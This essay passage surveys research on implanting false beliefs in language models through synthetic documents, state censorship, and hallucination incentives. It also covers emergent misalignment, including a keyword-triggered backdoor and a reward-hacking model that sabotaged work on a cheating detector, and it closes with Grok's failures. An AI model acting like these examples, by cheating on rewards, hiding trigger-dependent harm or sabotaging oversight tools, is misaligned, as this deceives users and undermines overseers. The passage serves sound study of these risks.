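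The most revealing failure was a false law of gravity, under which gravity at twice the distance is an eighth as strong instead of a quarter. Wang and colleagues found that Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but chose the true one when shown descriptions of both and asked which was right. Models are trained on thousands of pages about orbits, tides and satellites that fit only an inverse square law, whereas few pages depend on Dustin Johnson's plans. Falsehoods that contradict a lot of other knowledge are therefore harder to implant, as one would expect from the dependence claim.

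Greater capability did not make models better at rejecting falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues compared models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 70, and the larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models learn more from each document, including a false one. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the beliefs either. When Wang and colleagues trained their models further on mathematics, the false beliefs stayed as strong as before. This fits the argument from selection, since a false belief about oven temperature wouldn't cause wrong answers in mathematics. Training that scored a model on the cakes it baked might have removed that belief quickly.

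### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Training a model on a false fact can damage an ability that standard tests don't measure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, then tested them on general knowledge, science and mathematics. The scores stayed within the range of chance variation. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were real, some came from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, and some were inventions the models had never encountered, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model could tell the real things from the others, but the models trained on a false fact had lost much of this ability.

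The loss could matter a great deal. For example, a lawyer's AI assistant that can't tell real court cases from invented ones is dangerous, even if it does well on a chemistry exam.

It isn't clear that the falsehood itself did the damage. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, and began each document with a label stating the false fact. This model learnt to accept a falsehood when the label was present, but kept most of its ability to tell what is real. So a model can learn from many false documents without this harm, at least if something distinguishes them from the rest of its training data. Thousands of documents about one strange claim may have taught the other models that strange things generally exist.

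Slocum and colleagues found a different side effect, in which models kept bringing up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. A model that had learnt a false story about the approval of a drug for motor neurone disease might mention the drug when someone asked for help with a novel. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this but did not eliminate it.

All these experiments made fairly small changes to models weaker than today's best. Sutradhar and Roger's models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and they warn that a more capable model might more easily detect that an implanted fact conflicts with its existing knowledge.

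### Models that follow a state's political line

Chinese developers have done something similar on a larger scale. Rules that China introduced in 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the models avoid subjects such as Taiwan and the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or repeat the official line on them. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3%.

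These restrictions have not kept Chinese models from doing well at other things. DeepSeek reported that its R1 model, released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics competition, slightly above the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1. A month later, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about some 300 censored topics. In Perplexity's tests, the new version was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the old one. If the restrictions had made R1 worse at these tasks, removing them should have raised its scores.

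But a model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square may have accurate beliefs about it. Soviet geneticists who kept quiet about Lysenko knew he was wrong. Much of what looks like false belief in censored models may be silence, which makes them a better test of whether censorship reduces ability than of whether false beliefs do.

The restrictions may also do harm in tasks that seem unrelated to them. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the programs R1 wrote in its tests had severe security flaws. When the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. An ordinary programming test wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't mention Tibet. CrowdStrike guessed that political training had caused the problem by giving the model bad associations with certain words.

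Political training can also affect how other models handle less political topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their slant was weaker on questions further from politics, but it still affected how they did a separate task that measures gender bias.

A model can hold hundreds of political falsehoods and still be right about nearly everything else, because its makers train it on much the same science, code and news that other companies use. No one in these studies trained a leading system from scratch on a false picture of the world. That would take enormous work, because each falsehood requires others. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, had to decide whether the year would be a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Someone training a model from scratch to believe that the Earth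 is flat would have to rewrite every text about time zones, satellites and shipping routes to fit that belief.

Training on old books is an easier way to give a model a false but fairly consistent picture of the world. Late in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced a language model trained only on text from before 1913, which should contain nothing about penicillin or the expanding universe. The model has four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so if it did badly at a task, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its beliefs or its size.

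### Why confident false answers persist

Models also learn falsehoods that nobody meant to teach them. In 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues explained why some errors are almost inevitable in pre-training. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a rule. They argued that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that answers every question should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

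The model could still say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A student who takes such a test should always guess. OpenAI illustrated the problem with the results of two of its 2025 models on a test of obscure facts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer |
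|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual scoring, o4-mini wins by 24 to 22. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would win by −4 to −51.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so a model with a chance p of being right expects

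p − 3(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 75%, so guessing no longer pays.

Training that makes a model more useful can make its confidence less accurate. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap rose from under one percentage point after pre-training to about seven after the training that turned the model into an assistant.

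A model that answers more questions correctly also doesn't necessarily decline more often when it would otherwise be wrong. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave many models 6,000 difficult factual questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the most right, 53%. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, so it answered about 41% of all the questions incorrectly. Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, whose rates may be quite different.

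These errors show that a highly capable system can be wrong about many things, provided that most of them are obscure. They are weaker evidence that it can hold many false *beliefs*. A student who guesses "1743" in a history exam doesn't believe it, and if a model gives an answer but declines the same question when guessing is penalised, it probably didn't believe its answer either. A reader may still be badly misled, because nothing in the answer shows that it was a guess.

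### Emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful or hostile answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, because narrow training had led to broad bad behaviour.

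The effect required more than exposure to bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes. The model seems to have learnt something about what sort of assistant would secretly give people faulty code, and then behaved like that sort of assistant elsewhere.

Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation a few months later. They searched a misaligned model's internal activity for patterns that had grown stronger, and found one that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved a misaligned model's behaviour. They also produced the effect without any code, by training models to give wrong advice in a single field, such as health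 or car maintenance. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed the effect.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. That could be part of the cause, but Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained, and so had no safety training to erode.

The most important question for the dependence claim is whether these models also became less capable, and there is less evidence on this than on harm. In Betley's experiments with a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the training did some general damage, and about a third of the model's answers made little sense. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed later in 2025 that this damage was avoidable. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the resulting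 answers were harmful, while 99% remained coherent. A model could still give coherent answers after losing some skill at mathematics, but the bad behaviour clearly doesn't depend on a breakdown that would make the model useless.

More capable models were, if anything, more susceptible. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, gave harmful answers in up to half of cases.

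The harm can also stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular word appeared in the request. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about half the time when the word was present, but almost never when it was absent, so it would have seemed like an ordinary, competent assistant to anyone who didn't know the word.

Training can produce bad behaviour that a company did not intend to teach. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways of cheating on programming tasks, partly with synthetic documents, and then trained it on real tasks where cheating would work. As the model learnt to cheat in this way, which is known as reward hacking, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When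 the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

These results count against the idea that an AI's goals can be altered one at a time. A model learns from human writing that certain vices go together, so a developer who trained in one might get several. This could partly support Heylighen and Aaronson, because good behaviour seems to be linked in the same way and is easy to restore. But the links connect goals to each other and to ideas about people, without connecting bad goals to poor abilities. If anything, they make it easier to produce a capable system with thoroughly bad goals, since a few thousand examples of one fault may be enough.

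### Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and planned to make its AI safe by giving it the goal of seeking truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his explanation that a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI would be safe because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Musk has also often argued that forcing an AI to lie is dangerous, citing HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after being ordered to deceive them.

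Emergent misalignment gives the point about lying some support. OpenAI's researchers trained models to give people wrong advice, and the models then behaved worse in general. But Wang and colleagues trained models on thousands of false documents and saw little change on safety tests. The results may differ because a document about hot ovens implies only that ovens are hot, while an assistant that gives bad medical advice seems careless or malicious. If so, the danger comes from training an AI to mislead people rather than from its being wrong.

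The claim that a truth-seeking AI would be safe is much weaker. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity doesn't help the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity miserable to compare them with the other half. It might learn all it wanted from us and move on. Or it might find it more efficient to study simulated people and dispense with the real ones. It could do any of these things while holding only true beliefs. *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people mostly want truth because it helps them predict things and so get whatever else they want, which leaves open what else an AI would want.

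Alexander also doubted that anybody could build such an AI, because its training would fit more than one goal, as in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. A system rewarded for finding lost Mayan cities and exploring Neptune's moons may have learnt to value discovery, or to value certainty about where every atom in the solar system is. In the second case it might empty the solar system, because there would then be no atoms left to be uncertain about. Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

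Musk also worried about the Waluigi effect, named after a Nintendo character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. The idea is that teaching an AI what is good also teaches it what is bad, so a small change could turn it into its opposite. Alexander saw little evidence for this in 2023, noting that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler and that it had not started admiring him. Emergent misalignment has since made the worry look more reasonable, because a little training did turn well-behaved models hostile. But that training rewarded bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that teaching good behaviour creates the risk. Alexander's reply that a curious AI could just as easily flip into one that loves boredom also still applies.

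xAI's own model, Grok, has a poor record by Musk's standard. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. As If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts, Musk complained that changing the instructions did not fix the problem, which lay deeper in the model. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend.

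The day after the MechaHitler posts, xAI released Grok 4, which led several tests of reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored about 16%, nearly twice the previous best for a publicly available model. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, and xAI changed the model's instructions again. In November, Grok produced answers saying that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. xAI had built one of the strongest models of its time, yet had trouble keeping its answers truthful about politics or Musk.

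xAI evidently had not yet built the truth-seeking AI that Musk described, so Grok's failures don't refute his plan. But they do bear on his hope that aiming for truth would avoid the need to teach morality. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations because Grok had been altering photographs of real women and children to undress them when users asked. Grok could do this without any false beliefs, and knowing the truth about the people in the photographs did not give it a reason to refuse.
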